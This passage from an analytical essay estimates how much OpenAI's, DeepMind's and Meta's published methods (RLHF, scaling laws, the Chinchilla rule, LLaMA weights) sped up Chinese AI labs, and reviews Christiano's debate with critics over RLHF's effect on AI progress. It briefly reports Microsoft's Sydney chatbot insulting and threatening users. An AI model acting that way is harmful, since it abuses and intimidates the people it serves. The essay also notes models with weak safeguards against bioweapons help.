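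Chinese labs could therefore have learned to forecast a model's loss without OpenAI. However, Baidu didn't go on to build a model like GPT-3. Its study used recurrent networks for text, while OpenAI measured Transformers over a much wider range of sizes. OpenAI then spent millions of dollars training a far larger one on the prediction that it would work, and another company willing to do that would have been harder to find than another source for the formula.

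Chinese labs had no obvious independent source for the Chinchilla rule, DeepMind's correction of OpenAI's advice to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. That advice stood for 26 months, although every lab that followed it had a financial reason to check it. Google measured the best ratio of model size to training data again for PaLM 2 in May 2023, and DeepSeek did so in January 2024, but both already knew DeepMind's answer. They would probably have found the rule eventually without DeepMind, but these dates don't show when.

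### What could have replaced LLaMA?

Several large open-weight models appeared within a few months of LLaMA, three of them before it:

- **OPT** (May 2022) came from Meta and imitated GPT-3. It has up to 175 billion weights, though Meta gave out the largest version only on request.
- **BLOOM** (July 2022) has 176 billion weights and learned from text in 46 human languages, including Chinese. An international research project built it.
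- **GLM-130B** (August 2022) came from Tsinghua and handles Chinese and English.
- **Falcon-40B** (May 2023) came from a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi.

BLOOM, GLM-130B and OPT were all developed without LLaMA, but OPT was Meta's own model, so it isn't evidence of what would have happened without Meta. Falcon's developers didn't need LLaMA either, since they began training in December 2022, before it came out, though Meta's example may have encouraged them to release the weights.

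The three older models were too big for most people to use. At 2 bytes per weight, BLOOM needs 352 GB of memory, while LLaMA-7B needs 14 GB. OPT and BLOOM also came in sizes close to 7 billion weights, but their developers had trained those versions on only about 180 billion and 350 billion tokens, compared with a trillion for LLaMA-7B. The small BLOOM was still good enough for Beike, the property company, to build its first chatbots on.

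For Chinese users, the best substitute for LLaMA was probably ChatGLM-6B. Zhipu and Tsinghua released it in March 2023, less than three weeks after Meta announced LLaMA, which was too soon for Zhipu to have trained it in response. It was already a chatbot, it wrote good Chinese, and a compressed version ran on an ordinary gaming card. Researchers who mainly wanted a strong English model would have had to wait for Falcon-40B, which was weak in Chinese.

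Labs that wanted only LLaMA's design had alternatives too. EleutherAI helped popularise rotary embeddings in the West, used them in GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, and released the training code.

### What Meta passed on from OpenAI and DeepMind

Without OpenAI and DeepMind, Meta's models would have been different too. Meta trained the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 21.5 tokens per weight. This is close to the 20 tokens per weight of DeepMind's Chinchilla. If Meta had spent the same compute at the ratio of OpenAI's GPT-3, 1.7 tokens per weight, it would have trained a model with about 230 billion weights on 395 billion tokens.

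Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, that model's loss would have been only 0.7% higher (1.992 instead of 1.978), but it would have needed 3.5 times as much memory to run and 3.5 times as much compute to generate each token. DeepMind's rule therefore affected the size of Meta's models more than their quality, and LLaMA spread so widely because it was small enough for people to run.

DeepMind deserves only part of the credit for Meta's small models. Meta trained LLaMA-7B on about 150 tokens per weight, far more than DeepMind's Chinchilla paper recommends, because it wanted models that were cheap to run. A company with that aim might have made small models without the paper.

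RLHF also reached China through Meta. Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, released in July 2023, with RLHF, so anyone who downloaded it got the results in the weights, unlike people who started from the Llama 2 base model. Meta also used rejection sampling, a simpler method in which the model generates several answers, a reward model picks the best, and the model trains on that one. Even 01.AI, which didn't use RLHF for its chat model, cites the Llama 2 paper and LIMA in support of its small, hand-checked dataset.

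Chinese labs could easily have learned about other labs' methods without Meta. A lab that learned about RLHF from the Llama 2 paper, for example, could have read OpenAI's paper on it, published 16 months earlier.

### How long would the delays have been?

Baichuan released its RLHF-trained chat models in September 2023. If OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had never published anything on RLHF, Baichuan could have followed LIMA and fine-tuned its models without RLHF, as 01.AI did. 01.AI released Yi-Chat in November 2023, six months after LIMA was published. On the same timetable, Baichuan would have released its chat models two months later than it did. It already had more than 100,000 fine-tuning examples, so it might not have been delayed at all, but its chatbot would have been somewhat worse.

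The other estimates below come from the release dates of the substitutes.

| What is missing | What Chinese labs could have used | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 RLHF paper only | Anthropic's paper | 1 month at most |
| All RLHF papers from the three safety-motivated labs | Supervised fine-tuning | 0 to 2 months, and a worse chatbot |
| OpenAI's formula for predicting loss | The Baidu and MIT studies | None |
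| DeepMind's Chinchilla rule | Their own experiments | Unknown |
| LLaMA's weights, for a Chinese chatbot | BLOOM or ChatGLM-6B | Less than 1 month |
| LLaMA's weights, for a strong English base model | Falcon-40B | 3 months |

All these estimates assume that everything else, including ChatGPT's release, happened on schedule. That is a big assumption for RLHF, because OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had come out a year later or attracted less attention, Chinese companies might have been in less of a hurry to build chatbots. People who worry about AI safety have argued about this since early 2023, mostly without mentioning China.

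### Did RLHF speed up AI?

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work at OpenAI. He was the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, and later ran the team that applied the method to language models. He had always expected RLHF to fail for very capable systems, because people can't reliably judge the consequences of their actions. But he thought researchers had to get the simple method working before they could test better ones.

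He also denied that RLHF had sped up AI much, arguing that training on good examples worked nearly as well and that companies had more and more reason to develop RLHF themselves. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thought avoiding RLHF might even have backfired, because people would have underestimated language models for longer and then rushed to catch up.

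A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and pointed out that Anthropic was the only other lab with its own RLHF system at the time. Christiano found the $10 billion absurd until he learned that the critic was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment a year. He could accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He estimated that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks, while the critic thought it was more like eight to 16. Much of their remaining disagreement was about whether ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

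Both sides looked for evidence in OpenAI's earlier models. Christiano saw only a modest improvement from text-davinci-002, which had supervised training, to text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. But other commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* noted that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on answers that human reviewers had rated highly. Both models had therefore learned from human feedback, so comparing them shows only what reinforcement learning added, and some of the improvement may have come from better training data.

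In February 2023 the critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a second test. Sydney had insulted and threatened users, and one commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If the guess was right, the next-best method wasn't good enough for a product. However, Yi-Chat's later success suggests that careful supervised training can produce a chatbot people like.

The evidence since then mostly supports Christiano on quality. LIMA and Yi-Chat both did well without reinforcement learning, and Google's LaMDA suggests that other companies would soon have trained chatbots on human ratings. The critic has a better case on safety. RLHF made it easier to stop a chatbot from saying things that embarrass its owner, and LIMA, which didn't use it, did badly on malicious prompts.

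Conjecture, a London AI safety company, disputed the claim that somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). Few researchers worked at the frontier before ChatGPT, and they were under little commercial pressure, so an obvious idea could go unused for years. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. A small group of people around the game AI Dungeon knew about it for a few years before it became widely known.

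That is a good objection to assuming that every substitute comes quickly. Conjecture's other main argument, that small early gains have large effects because progress is exponential, is weaker. If capabilities double every year and a discovery raises them by 2%, every later milestone arrives about ten days early. The capability gap keeps growing, but the milestones stay only ten days ahead unless the discovery also speeds up progress. ChatGPT may have done that by attracting investment, so the argument depends on how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF.

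### Applying the argument to China

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, makes a version of the critics' case that applies more directly to China. He thinks RLHF was crucial to ChatGPT's launch because it made the chatbot polite enough for users, governments and the media. His larger worry is that other developers can use alignment techniques and leave out the safeguards. He gives DeepSeek as one example, because its models seemed to him to have few or no safeguards against helping with biological weapons. On this view, publishing RLHF helped foreign competitors make a better product but didn't make all of their models safe.

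Chinese labs' record is more mixed than that. Baichuan used RLHF to make its models less harmful, and DeepSeek used a safety reward model for R1, but neither fact shows that their safeguards against biological weapons were effective. Yi-Chat also weakens the argument, because a lab that wanted only the commercial benefits could get most of them from supervised fine-tuning.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) more directly addresses whether labs with little compute, including most Chinese ones, could find new methods themselves. Epoch AI doubts that they would usually be first, because testing a new idea at scale takes so much compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI lists modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models among the inventions of compute-rich labs. Baidu's 2017 study and DeepSeek's GRPO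 and compressed attention are partial exceptions. Epoch AI praises the two DeepSeek methods as signs of good research taste.

Copying a method is much faster than inventing one, even when the inventor says little about it. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months using limited public information. Several labs followed OpenAI's o1 with similar models within months. If OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without publishing its RLHF method, and Chinese labs had also needed seven months to reproduce it, they would have had it by June 2023. Adding the three months that Epoch AI allows for a new training run gives September, the month Baichuan released its RLHF models.
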